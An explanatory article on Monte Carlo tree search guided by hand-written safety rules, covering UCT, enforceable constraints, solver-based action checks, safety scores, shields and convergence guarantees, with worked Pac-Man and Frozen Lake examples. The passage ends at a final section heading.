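# Hand-written expert constraints in Monte Carlo tree search: guarantees, failures and the effect of horizon length

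## How does Monte Carlo tree search choose an action in a world of chance?

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a planning method for problems in which a program can simulate the possible outcomes of its actions but cannot examine them all. Starting from the present situation, the program samples possible futures, keeps a running average of how well each available action has turned out, and later samples the more successful actions more often. The samples are recorded as a tree, with the present situation as the root and possible futures as the branches. In the doctoral thesis *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Advice*, Chakraborty (2023) calls AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one, the most significant use of MCTS.

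In their survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021) observed that the basic method often needs to be adapted to the problem in games with very many moves per turn, real-time games, and practical areas such as transport, scheduling and security. An expert can adapt it by writing a rule that the search must follow, such as "never risk a collision". Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin (2020), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs*, called such rules "advice" and worked out conditions under which the search keeps its mathematical guarantees.

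### States, actions and chance

The usual model for decisions under chance is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Richard Bellman introduced in 1957. It has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, and, for each state s and action a, a probability distribution P(s,a) over next states. Taking action a in state s earns a reward R(s,a), which may be negative. The state s in which planning stops earns a terminal reward R_T(s). "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the process got there.

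A strategy is a complete plan of behaviour: for any history so far, it gives the action to take, or a probability for each action. Following a strategy for H steps produces a path s₀, a₀, s₁, and so on up to s_H, with total reward

R(s₀,a₀) + R(s₁,a₁) + … + R(s_{H−1},a_{H−1}) + R_T(s_H).

Chance makes the same strategy produce different paths on different occasions. The worth of a strategy is therefore its expected total reward, the average over all its paths with each path weighted by its probability. H is the planning horizon, and Val^H(s) stands for the highest expected total reward that any strategy can reach in H steps from s. Bellman's recursion computes it backwards, from no steps left to H steps left:

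Val^{i+1}(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ R(s,a) + Σ P(s,a)(s′) · Val^i(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

A toy process from Chakraborty's thesis illustrates the recursion. A walker is either moving or fallen. Walking earns a reward of 1 and never causes a fall, while running earns 2 but causes a fall with probability 0.3. Trying to stand up again gives a reward of −1 and succeeds with probability 0.7. Terminal rewards are assumed to be zero. With one step left, running is worth 2, walking is worth 1, and being fallen is worth −1. With two steps left, walking is worth 1 + 2 = 3 and running is worth 2 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 3.1. Running is still better, but its advantage has shrunk from 1 to 0.1, and it remains 0.1 with three steps left (4.2 against 4.1). A planner that looks only one step ahead therefore overestimates the advantage of running tenfold, because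 it misses the penalty for a fall, which comes one step later.

### Two test games

Most of the experiments on hand-written rules use two games, and both are MDPs.

In Pac-Man, the player moves through a walled grid and tries to eat every food pellet while avoiding the ghosts. The player loses 1 point per step, gains 10 per pellet and 500 for clearing the grid, and loses 500 for touching a ghost, which ends the game. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues used grids of 9 by 21 and 27 by 28 squares. The smaller grid holds only 25 pellets, so touching a ghost loses twice as many points as all its pellets earn. A game that reaches 300 steps without a result counts as a draw. A state records where Pac-Man and the ghosts are, which pellets remain, and which way each ghost last moved, since ghosts may not reverse. The player chooses Pac-Man's moves, and chance determines the ghosts' moves.

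How a ghost moves depends on its type. A random ghost picks uniformly among its legal moves. A directional ghost takes the legal move that brings it closest to Pac-Man, measured along rows and columns, with probability 0.9, and otherwise picks a legal move at random. Because the random pick can also be the closest move, the ghost takes that move about 93% of the time at a crossing with three legal moves. The difference between the types matters for safety rules, because a rule based only on which ghost moves are possible treats both types alike.

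Frozen Lake is a simpler example, in which a robot crosses a slippery grid to reach a target, with holes and walls in the way. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) models slipping by giving the intended direction weight 10, each sideways direction weight 1 unless a wall blocks it, and the reverse direction weight 0. Away from walls, the robot therefore moves as intended with probability 10/12, about 83%, and slips to each side with probability 1/12. Falling into a hole ends the run. The only reward is a terminal reward of 1 at the target, so the expected total reward is the probability of reaching the target in time.

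Results on "Frozen Lake" do not always assume the same chance of slipping. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes the version in the software collection OpenAI Gym, where the robot moves in the intended direction only one time in three and otherwise slides sideways. A step past a hole then carries a one-in-three risk of falling in, compared with one in twelve in the version above. Even with the lower risk, some layouts have no safe route. Chakraborty and colleagues computed that the best possible strategy earns 0.827 in one 10 by 10 layout. In either version, a robot next to a hole can step directly away from it without risk, because it never slips backwards.

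### Why not compute the best strategy outright?

For a small enough MDP, exact computation is the better choice, and probabilistic model checkers are built for it. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on one such program, Storm, which builds the model with all its states, simplifies it, and then solves a set of Bellman-type equations. The tutorial's running example is a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. A smaller version of the game has 90 states and the full game has around 22,500, and Storm can easily handle both.

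Storm and similar tools can typically handle models of up to about 10⁸ states, according to Chakraborty and colleagues. The small Pac-Man grid has about 10¹⁶ states and the larger one about 10²³. These counts are so large because the possibilities for each part of a state multiply. Each of the 25 pellets is either eaten or not, which alone gives 2²⁵, or more than 33 million, combinations, and each of these can occur with many placements of Pac-Man and four ghosts. *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage* (2015) describes this general problem as "state space explosion", in which the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables and parallel components while memory stays limited. Its method moves some of the storage from main memory to disk, but even at one byte per state, the small Pac-Man grid would fill ten thousand terabytes.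 Frozen Lake on a 10 by 10 grid has at most a hundred positions, so exact methods solve it easily, and a search's results can be compared with the exact solution.

Receding-horizon planning avoids this explosion by choosing an action only for the current state, instead of planning for every state. The program searches for an action that begins a good H-step strategy, plays it, observes the random outcome, and plans another H steps from the new state. For a large class of MDPs, if H is long enough, this method achieves almost the best possible long-run average reward. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues set H to 10 in Pac-Man.

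A ten-step horizon often ends before the next important event. When no pellet or ghost is within reach, all ten-step paths earn the same score, so the planner needs terminal rewards to choose between them. The lecture slides *Monte Carlo Tree Search for MDPs* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) present these rewards as estimates of long-term behaviour for use when the horizon H is too short. In Pac-Man, they are higher when Pac-Man ends up close to food and far from ghosts. These estimates are partly guesswork written by hand, and the quality of play depends partly on them.

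Even a window of ten steps is too large to search in full. At an open crossing, Pac-Man has up to four moves and each of the four ghosts has up to three, so a single step can lead to 4 × 3⁴ = 324 outcomes. Corridors allow fewer moves, but the number of outcomes still grows exponentially over the ten steps, so Monte Carlo tree search samples them.

### One iteration of the search

MCTS grows its tree a little at a time. Each node stands for a path from the root, so the same position reached by two routes occupies two nodes. For every node, and for every action at that node, the program stores a visit count and an average reward. An iteration then goes through four steps. (Busatto-Gaston and colleagues count three, because they treat expansion as the end of selection.)

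In the selection step, the program starts at the root, picks an action by a formula given below, and draws the next state according to the probabilities of the MDP. It repeats this at each node it reaches until it arrives at a path that is not yet in the tree or at depth H. If the path is new, the expansion step adds it to the tree as a node. At depth H, the program uses the terminal reward as the value and doesn't need to estimate it.

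Any other new node gets its first value from simulation. In the standard version, the program continues from the node to depth H with random actions, repeats this a fixed number of times, and averages the total rewards. The 2020 Pac-Man experiments used 100 such continuations per new node and 100 iterations per move. The first value is crude because it measures how well a player who moves at random would do from that point, so a position that a careful player would win can score poorly. Later visits to the node refine the estimate.

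Backpropagation passes the result back up the tree. The program adds one to the visit count of every node and action on the path. It then updates each average by multiplying the old average by the old count, adding the new reward, and dividing by the new count. The reward passed to each node covers only what happened from that node onwards. When the program runs out of time or iterations, it plays the action with the highest average at the root.

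### The UCT formula

The remaining question is how selection should divide its visits. If it always took the action with the best average so far, one unlucky early sample could bury a good action for ever. If it spread visits evenly, it would waste most of them on bad actions. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, solved this in 2006 by treating every node as a separate bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler in front of a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, who must find the best machine while losing as little as possible on the others. Their algorithm goes by the name UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", and in the now common form it picks the action with the highest

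average(a) + C · √( ln N / n(a) ),

where N is the number of visits to the node, n(a) the number of times action a was chosen there, and C a constant. The second term is a bonus for neglect. It falls as an action collects visits and creeps up while others get the attention. An untried action has an infinite bonus, so each gets at least one try.

In this example, the root has 100 visits, rewards are scaled to between 0 and 1, and C = 1. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.605.

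| Action | Average | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.62 | 60 | 0.277 | 0.897 |
| Up | 0.55 | 30 | 0.392 | 0.942 |
| Right | 0.30 | 10 | 0.679 | 0.979 |

The next visit goes to Right, the action with the worst average, because that average is still uncertain after only ten samples. Suppose that visit returns 0.20. The average for Right becomes (10 × 0.30 + 0.20) / 11 = 0.291 and its score drops to 0.939, so the following visit goes to Up. If the search had stopped at this point, the program would have played Left, since the bonus affects only which actions are sampled.

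The constant C strongly affects which action gets the visit. With C = 0.5, the three scores in the table become 0.759, 0.746 and 0.639, so Left gets it. The theory behind the bonus was developed for slot machines whose payouts stay the same. In a tree, an action's payouts drift because the choices below it improve as the search continues. Kocsis and Szepesvári adjusted the size of the bonus for this drift and argued that the chance of choosing a wrong action at the root goes to zero as the number of iterations grows.

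### What an average can hide

An action in an MDP can lead to any of several states, whereas a move in a game like chess leads to one position. The program cannot choose which state follows, so it values the action by averaging over the good and bad outcomes.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, give an example with two actions. One always returns 5, and the other returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 5, so a search that stores only averages cannot distinguish them, even though a planner meant to limit poor outcomes should take the sure 5.

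When the loss is rarer and larger, the average can favour the dangerous action outright. Suppose Pac-Man can step onto a pellet with a 1% risk of meeting a ghost there, or onto an empty square with no risk. Looking one step ahead, the pellet is worth 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × (−501) = 3.9 points and the empty square −1. The pellet has the higher average until the risk of capture reaches about 2%. With a longer horizon, the loss from capture also includes the points Pac-Man would have earned in the rest of the game, so the threshold is lower but still above zero.

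Whether this is a fault depends on the rewards. If a 500-point penalty accurately reflects how bad a loss is, the gamble is correct, and a rule against it lowers the average score. An expert who writes "never risk a collision" for a real vehicle usually means that no amount of reward makes up for a collision. In *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025) have such settings in mind, such as driving and medical decisions, when they call standard MCTS "blind to rare but catastrophic cost".

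Sampling causes a separate problem, even when the rewards are right. A disaster with a probability of 1% fails to appear in 50 independent samples about 60% of the time, and the search then values the pellet at 9 points. If the disaster appears once in the first ten samples, the average falls to −42. The average settles near the true value of 3.9 only after many more visits than a search of 100 iterations can give to one action among several.

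### Where a rule can enter

An expert's rule could narrow the choice of actions in two steps of the iteration. One is selection, in which the program picks among the actions at each node of the tree. A selection rule removes some of them before the UCT formula applies, so the search never explores what follows them, and the program never plays those removed at the root. In Pac-Man, such a rule might remove every move after which the ghosts could force a capture within the next few steps. Kocsis and Szepesvári noted that halving the number of actions at every level of a tree of depth D reduces the work by a factor of 2^D, which is 1,024 for ten steps. They meant actions that the search itself had found to be poor, but a rule can discard such actions before the first sample.

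During simulation, the program samples continuations to give a new node its first value. A simulation rule filters these, for instance by discarding every continuation in which a ghost catches Pac-Man. The rule leaves all actions in the tree available and changes only the starting estimates. A continuation may pass because Pac-Man moved well or because the ghosts happened to turn away, so the average over the continuations that pass is optimistic.

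## How is a hand-written rule turned into a restriction on the search?

An expert's rule such as "Pac-Man never touches a ghost" describes whole stretches of play, but the search has to accept or reject single actions. A program therefore first needs the rule as a formula that is true or false for any given path through the game. It then has to work out which actions let Pac-Man keep the rule whatever the random outcomes are.

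### From a sentence to a formula

If "loss" means that Pac-Man shares a square with a ghost, the rule for a path of H steps becomes

for every step t from 0 to H: not loss(s_t).

In logical notation, this is □≤H ¬loss, where the box means "always". Busatto-Gaston and colleagues allow any condition that a finite path either meets or fails, so an expert could also require something to happen by a deadline or events to happen in a certain order.

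To reason about all paths at once, the program rewrites the formula with Boolean variables, such as "Pac-Man is on square (3, 4) at step 2". One group of clauses encodes how the game works. If Pac-Man is on a given square and plays a given action, he is on a given neighbouring square one step later. Another group encodes the rule that Pac-Man and a ghost never have the same position at the same step. Every assignment of values that satisfies all the clauses corresponds to exactly one legal path that keeps the rule. The formula grows only in proportion to H, although the number of paths grows exponentially.

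The formula can leave out much of the game. Pac-Man and a ghost get at most two squares closer per step, so a ghost more than six squares away can't reach him within three steps. The pellets don't affect safety either, and Chakraborty and colleagues report that leaving them out reduces the model of the small grid from 10¹⁶ states to 10⁷. Chakraborty proves in his thesis that a strategy found in the smaller model has the same probability of staying safe in the full game, because the ghosts move the same way whatever Pac-Man has eaten.

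### Why the formula cannot prune actions by itself

An action can lead to many paths, and the formula may hold for only some of them. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues point to a position in the small grid where Pac-Man can go left while a red ghost is nearby. If the ghost then goes up, the path satisfies the formula. But the ghost may instead move so that Pac-Man loses, and once he has gone left he cannot prevent this.

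Keeping every action that starts at least one path satisfying the formula would prune too little, because it would keep "left" even though that action satisfies the formula only if the ghost makes a favorable move. Deleting the unfavorable ghost moves from the tree and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 would be worse. If the ghost made the deadly move 40% of the time, the search would value "left" as if that never happened, and no number of further visits would correct the error.

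A useful test for keeping an action must allow for every move the ghosts could make, but it can assume that Pac-Man will respond sensibly. Requiring every later path to satisfy the formula would rule out almost every action, because Pac-Man can nearly always run into a ghost some steps later.

### Enforceable rules

An enforceable rule is one that the agent can keep whatever the random outcomes turn out to be. The exact definition uses a permissive plan, which gives a set of allowed actions for each path so far, instead of a single action. A rule is enforceable from a state over H steps if there is a permissive plan such that

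- the H-step paths that satisfy the rule are exactly those that can arise when the agent stays within the plan, and
- the plan always leaves at least one action until the H steps are over.

An enforceable rule therefore accepts either all possible outcomes of an action or none of them. This lets the search remove whole actions without changing the outcome probabilities of those that remain. The proof that the restricted search still converges depends on this property.

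"Never touch a ghost" cannot be enforced directly, because the same action by Pac-Man can keep or break the rule depending on how the ghost moves. The program therefore extracts the largest enforceable part of the rule. There is always a single largest part, because any two permissive plans that keep the rule can be merged into one that allows whatever either of them allows. The extracted rule is stricter than the original because it also excludes traps, the states from which Pac-Man can no longer be sure of avoiding a collision.

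The rule can't be enforced from some positions. If ghosts close in from both ends of a corridor, for example, no action is safe against all their moves.

### The test for a single action

The program doesn't have to write out the extracted rule in full, which could be impractically large. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that it can test one action at a time. With k steps left to check, the extracted rule allows action a₀ exactly when

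∀s₁ ∃a₁ ∀s₂ ∃a₂ … ∀s_k : the path so far, continued by a₀ s₁ a₁ s₂ … s_k, satisfies the rule.

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there is". The formula means that whatever state follows a₀, there is a next action such that, whatever state follows that action, there is another, and so on to the end. This covers every state with a probability above zero, however small.

The order of the symbols matters too. Since a₁ comes after s₁, Pac-Man can choose his second action after seeing where the ghost went. If all the actions came first, the test would require a fixed sequence of moves that works wherever the ghost goes.

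A toy maze illustrates the test over two steps. Six squares, numbered 1 to 6, form a ring, and a dead-end square is attached to square 1. Pac-Man starts on square 1 and a single ghost starts on square 3. Both must move one square per step. Unlike in the real game, the ghost may turn round, so its first move can be to square 2 or 4.

| Pac-Man's first action | If the ghost goes to 2 | If the ghost goes to 4 | Result |
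|---|---|---|---|
| To square 2 | Caught at once | Can return safely to 1 | Removed |
| Into the dead end | Must return to 1, where the ghost may also go | Can return safely to 1 | Removed |
| To square 6 | Can go on safely to 5 | Can return safely to 1 | Kept |

Each of the three actions starts at least one path on which Pac-Man is never caught, so the formula alone would remove none of them. A one-step test would remove only the move to square 2. Looking a second step ahead reveals the dead end, where Pac-Man is trapped if the ghost goes to square 2.

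The move to square 6 passes only because Pac-Man can react to the ghost's move. Square 5 is dangerous if the ghost went to 4, and square 1 is dangerous if it went to 2, so neither second move is safe in both cases. But each ghost move leaves Pac-Man one safe reply.

### Asking a solver during the search

General-purpose programs can answer such questions. A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a Boolean formula and looks for an assignment of values that makes it true. A solver for quantified Boolean formulas (QBF) also handles formulas in which "for all" and "there is" alternate.

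At a node of the search tree, the program tests each action separately. It fixes the variables that describe the path so far and the action being tested, then quantifies the ghosts' later moves with "for all" and Pac-Man's with "there is". The solver returns true or false, and UCT chooses among the actions for which it returned true.

With four moves for Pac-Man and three for each of four ghosts at every step, one action can lead to about 8.5 million continuations over three steps and about 3 × 10²⁴ over ten. A solver doesn't have to list them one by one, but its work still depends heavily on how many times the quantifiers alternate. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues therefore searched with a planning horizon H of 10 but checked the rule over a horizon h of only 3. When no action passed the check, their program removed none and searched as usual.

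What a three-step check guarantees about step four is a separate problem, but in some cases a one-step check is enough for the whole game. If every state that is not bad has an action that is certain to lead to another state that is not bad, Pac-Man can keep choosing such actions forever. This holds when there is only one ghost and the maze has no dead ends.

### Filtering the simulations

A simulation rule is easier to apply because it doesn't have to be enforceable. It affects only a new node's first value, which later visits can correct, so the plain formula is enough.

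The simplest method is rejection sampling, in which the program samples continuations until one satisfies the formula. If none does within a fixed number of attempts, the node gets the value 0, the lowest possible when rewards are scaled to between 0 and 1.

Rejection leaves the relative probabilities of the safe paths unchanged. Let w(p) be the probability of sampling path p, and W the total probability of all safe paths, meaning those that satisfy the rule. The program accepts a safe path p on attempt i with probability w(p) · (1 − W)^{i−1}. Summing over all attempts gives w(p)/W, the probability of p given that the rule holds. The average number of attempts per sample is 1/W, which is less than two if 60% of random continuations avoid the ghosts and 50 if only 2% do.

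Alternatively, a solver can produce only paths that satisfy the formula. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues used UniGen, a tool that draws almost uniformly from the satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula. This avoids failed attempts but changes the distribution, since a path with an unlikely ghost move is drawn about as often as one with a likely move. A related tool, WeightGen, can weight the paths by their probabilities but is slower.

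In later experiments with Pac-Man, Chakraborty found that rejection was much faster than solver-based sampling and had a similar win rate. Checking a path by comparing a few positions along it takes little computation, so a solver is likely to be worth using only where safe continuations are so rare that rejection discards nearly every sampled path.

### A score instead of a yes or no

The quantifier test is no help in a position where every action carries some risk. An action with a 1% chance of disaster and one with a 90% chance both fail, and the 2020 program then kept them both. Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the test in 2023 with a safety score, the best achievable probability of staying safe for h steps after taking action a in state s:

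η_h(s,a) = the maximum, over all strategies that begin with a, of the probability of meeting no bad state within h steps.

The score follows a recursion like Bellman's, with survival in place of reward:

η_k(s,a) = Σ P(s,a)(s′) · max over a′ of η_{k−1}(s′,a′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′ that are not bad, and the maximum counts as 1 when no steps are left. The selection rule then keeps the actions with

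η_h(s,a) ≥ t · (the highest score of any action in s),

where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. With t = 1, only the safest actions remain.

Suppose the ghost in the toy maze chooses each of its two moves with probability 0.5. Moving to square 2 then has a two-step score of 0.5, the dead end has 0.75, and moving to square 6 has 1. An action passes the quantifier test over h steps exactly when its h-step score is 1, so with t = 1 both methods keep only the move to square 6.

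The quantifier test and the score give different results if a wall blocks the way to square 6. Both remaining actions fail the quantifier test, so the search would consider them equally. The score is still higher for the dead end, at 0.75 against 0.5, and using it with t = 1 removes the move to square 2.

However, a threshold below 1 can keep a risky action even when a safe one is available. With t = 0.7 and no wall, the rule would keep both the safe move to square 6 and the dead end, which carries a 25% risk.

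To compute the scores, Chakraborty and colleagues ran the model checker Storm on a reduced model that left out the pellets and included only states within h steps of the current one. This reduction let them look 8 steps ahead instead of 3. Unlike the quantifier test, the score uses the ghosts' probabilities, so it depends on how accurate they are.

### Pruning at the root or at every node

The 2020 program was designed to apply its three-step test at every selection step in the tree. The eight-step score was too slow to compute that often. Computing it for one position added 8 seconds to a decision that otherwise took 9, and the tree contained up to 40 nodes, so scoring every node could have added more than five minutes to a move. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore applied the exact score only at the root.

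Pruning only the root is enough to control which action the program plays. But the search still tries reckless actions deeper in the tree, which uses up visits and lowers the averages of the positions that lead to them. These averages are misleading because the program will apply the rule again when it reaches those positions in the real game, so it won't play those actions. With pruning at every node, the search values each action on the assumption that later moves will also follow the rule.

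To make pruning at every node fast enough to be practical, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the eight-step score. The network produces a score in 3 milliseconds, but the score is approximate, so they set the threshold t to 0.9. All four versions in their comparison also used the simulation rule, and each played 100 games on the small grid against four random ghosts.

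| Selection rule | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Exact score at the root | 90% |
| Neural network at the root | 71% |
| Neural network at every node | 87% |

Replacing the exact score with the network at the root lowered the result from 90% to 71%. Applying the same network throughout the tree raised it to 87%. With 100 games per version, the gain from 71% to 87% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 87% and 90% is too small to show which version is better. An exact score at every node might do better still, but it required too much computation to test.

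The network also moves most of the computation to before the game. Generating its data and training it took 9,000 hours of processor time, so it saves time overall only after about 4 million calls, or roughly 40,000 games. Using it also loses the guarantee. When Pac-Man followed the safety scores without any search, he survived 300 steps in 70% of games with the exact scores and in 58% with the network's approximations.

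### Shields

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error, reached a similar idea in a different way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes the classical shield, which is built from a simplified model of the environment and a safety rule written in temporal logic. The shield blocks unsafe actions during learning and works the same way with any learning algorithm. In all the paper's learning tasks, the shielded programs performed at least as well as the unshielded ones.

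A classical shield checks the same kind of condition as the quantifier test, but over an unlimited future and for every state in advance. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the construction with a drone that flies between buildings in wind. The construction first drops the probabilities and treats the wind as an opponent that may choose any possible outcome. The program then works backwards from the crashes. It marks every state in which each available action could lead to a crash or to a state already marked, and repeats this until it finds no more. The marked states are the traps. From any unmarked state, the drone has an action that is certain to lead to another unmarked state, so it can stay safe indefinitely.

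The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model, and afterwards the program can look up the allowed actions almost instantly. The on-the-fly methods never build the whole model, but they need a new calculation at each position and look only h steps ahead. Könighofer and colleagues say that current shielding methods can handle billions of states. The small Pac-Man grid has far more than that, at 10¹⁶ states, but without the pellets it has 10⁷, which is well within the limit.

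A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe. A selection rule works like a pre-shield that also covers the simulated moves inside the tree. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues note that a ready-made shield could serve as a selection rule in this way. A post-shield placed after an ordinary tree search would be a poorer fit, because the search would use samples on actions that the shield then replaces.

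Classical shields restrict the agent as little as absolute safety allows. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call this property maximal permissiveness, meaning that the shield never interferes with behaviour that is already safe. Extracting the largest enforceable part of a rule serves the same purpose over a limited number of steps. Shields that tolerate a small risk are harder to design, because risks that are acceptable one at a time can add up.

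There may also be no strategy that is safe forever. In Pac-Man, for example, several ghosts together can create such a position, and a classical shield then has no safe action to allow. A three-step test checks only for losses within three steps, so in the same position it can still separate the moves that risk such a loss from those that don't.

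## Does the restricted search still find the best action?

A selection rule permanently deletes actions, and a simulation rule gives new nodes overly optimistic values, so either could lead the search to a worse action. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues argued that neither does so in the long run if the selection rule meets two conditions. Their proof relies on the original analysis of UCT, which was later found to have a gap.

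### The convergence theorem

The theorem covers a search from state s₀ with planning horizon H and rewards scaled to between 0 and 1. The selection rule must be enforceable over the H steps and meet the optimality condition, which means it allows at least one strategy with the highest possible expected total reward over those steps. The simulation rule can be anything.

Let V_n be the average reward at the root after n iterations. Then

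|E[V_n] − Val^H(s₀)| = O((ln n)/n),

and the probability that the search ends up preferring an action that is not optimal goes to zero as n grows.

The formula bounds the bias, which is the error in E[V_n], the average root value over many independent runs of the search. A single run can be further off. The O means "at most a constant times", and (ln n)/n falls from 0.046 at 100 iterations to 0.0009 at 10,000. The constant depends on the game, and the theorem doesn't give its value.

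"Optimal" here means best over H steps. In Pac-Man, the search converges to the first move of the best ten-step strategy, as valued by the hand-written terminal rewards, and that move may not be the best for the whole game. Whether the optimality condition holds also depends on H. A rule against entering a certain dead end may do no harm over ten steps, but over thirty it may block the only way to the last pellet.

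### How the proof works

The proof starts from the full tree of H-step futures and deletes every action that the selection rule forbids. Because the rule is enforceable, it removes whole actions and doesn't change the outcome probabilities of the others. The pruned tree is therefore a smaller MDP. The restricted search stays within the pruned tree and applies the usual UCT formula to the remaining actions at each node, so it is the same as ordinary search on that tree.

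The pruned tree has the same best value as the full tree. Every strategy in the pruned tree is also available in the full tree and earns the same there, so pruning can't raise the best value. By the optimality condition, at least one best strategy survives, so pruning can't lower it either. Any action that is optimal in the pruned tree is therefore also optimal in the full tree. This holds even if the rule deletes some of several equally good actions.

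It remains to show that ordinary search converges whatever first values the simulations produce. A node's first value counts as one visit, so after n visits its average is

(first value + sum of the n − 1 later rewards) / n.

With rewards between 0 and 1, even a completely wrong first value shifts this average by at most 1/n, or 0.01 after 100 visits. The later rewards can contain the first values of deeper nodes, but the tree is finite and each node supplies a first value only once. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues therefore work upwards from the bottom of the tree. In the lowest layer of choices, where terminal rewards take the place of first values, the rewards of each action are independent samples from a fixed distribution, so their averages converge. One level up, the averages also converge because the search increasingly chooses the best actions in the layer below. The same argument applies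 at each level up to the root.

The proof applies to any fixed method of deleting whole actions that always leaves at least one at each node. The remaining paths are then exactly those of a permissive plan, which is the definition of an enforceable rule. This covers the three-step test in the 2020 program, which kept all actions when none passed, and the later safety scores. In each case, the search converges to the best strategy that remains after the deletions. Whether that strategy is also the best overall depends on the optimality condition.

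### When the rule removes the best action

In a simplified version of the earlier choice between a risky pellet and a safe empty square, the risky action gains 10 points but loses 500 with probability p, and the safe action gains nothing. The risky action is worth 10 − 500p on average, so it is better when p is below 0.02. A rule against any risk therefore removes the better action whenever p is between 0 and 0.02.

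| Chance of losing 500 points | Average value of the risky action | Points lost through the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 1% | 5 | 5 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | −15 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the search converges to the constrained optimum of 0, the best value among strategies that follow the rule. More iterations make this estimate more precise but can't recover the missing points, because the search never samples the deleted action.

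In their Pac-Man example, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues assume that an unsafe action is always worse on average than a safe one, and they note that a large enough penalty for losing ensures this. The penalty must exceed the gain from the unsafe action divided by the risk of losing, so for the same gain, a smaller risk requires a larger penalty.

A penalty of 500 for being caught may be too small to justify the rule. A pellet might lie in a corridor where Pac-Man gets caught only if two directional ghosts each make one particular unlikely turn. At a crossing with three legal moves, a directional ghost makes such a turn with probability 0.1/3, or 3.3%. Both ghosts do so with probability 0.11%, which lowers Pac-Man's expected score by about 0.6 points, while the pellet is worth 10. The rule would be right about this corridor only if the penalty were at least about 9,000. Whether such positions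 matter much in practice is unknown. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues could not compute the optimal moves because the game has 10¹⁶ states, so they measured wins and scores instead of how often the search chose correctly.

If the rule can be enforced over the whole planning horizon, the size of the penalty for losing does not affect the restricted search. No path in the pruned tree touches a ghost, so the penalty is never included in the averages, and the search converges to the same action whether the penalty is 500 points or 50,000. The penalty only determines whether this best safe action is also the best action under the game's scoring.

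Replacing the rule with a very large penalty makes small differences in reward harder to detect. An unrestricted search that scales its rewards to between 0 and 1 has to fit the penalty into that range. In Pac-Man, a pellet takes up about 0.009 of the range with a penalty of 500 and about 0.001 with a penalty of 9,000. The number of samples needed to distinguish two actions grows with the inverse square of the gap between their values, so the search would need about 75 times as many samples to detect a difference of one pellet with the larger penalty.

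The optimality condition applies to the whole strategy, not just its first action. Suppose action A leads to a place where Pac-Man can either take the gamble above at p = 0.01, worth 5 points, or decline it for 0. Action B earns 3 points for certain. The rule allows both A and B, since Pac-Man can still play safely after A. Without the rule, A is better by 5 to 3. With the rule, Pac-Man must decline the gamble, so A is worth 0 and the search converges to B. B is the right choice if the program will apply the same rule on its next move.

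### Optimistic first values at small budgets

Simulation rules can't change which action the search converges to, but they can distort its value estimates before it converges. Suppose that after a risky move, Pac-Man gains 10 points with probability 0.8 and is captured, losing 500, with probability 0.2. The risky move is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 500 = −92 points, while a safe move is worth 2. If the simulation rule discards every continuation with a capture, the risky move's initial estimate is 10, higher than the safe move's 2.

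In general, the filter raises a move's value by the probability of an unsafe continuation times the difference between the average safe and unsafe rewards, here 0.2 × 510 = 102 points. If that difference is about the same for every move, the moves most likely to lead to an unsafe continuation get the largest boost.

Later visits correct the error because the filter applies only to a node's first value. In the selection step, the program draws the ghosts' moves with their true probabilities, so about one visit in five ends in a capture. No continuation from a captured position satisfies the rule, so the program gives that node the lowest possible value. One capture is usually enough to reverse the order of the moves. For example, five results of 10 and one of −500 average −75. The UCT formula sends more visits to the move that looks best, which speeds up the correction. Still, ten such visits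 pass without a capture about 11% of the time.

This correction works only for dangers that the tree has already reached. The 2020 experiments used 100 iterations per decision, so each of four moves at a crossing gets about 25 visits if the search spreads them evenly. Four ghosts with three equally likely moves each can respond in 81 ways, so about 22 of the 25 visits lead to a position that is not yet in the tree. Each of these new nodes gets a filtered first value, which provides information about captures on the next step but almost none about later ones. The tree grows deeper in corridors because the ghosts have fewer moves there, but at this budget the averages at the root still consist largely of first values, and a theorem about the limit gives little protection. The three-step selection rule partly compensates for this.

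Unfiltered simulations can instead undervalue an action, because they move Pac-Man at random. Suppose a careful player would always survive and gain 10 points, but a random one gets caught 60% of the time and loses 500. The unfiltered value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 500 = −296, while the filtered value is 10, which is correct. The filter therefore helps when captures result from Pac-Man's random moves, but it misleads when they result from chance in the ghosts' moves.

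### Stronger simulations, weaker search

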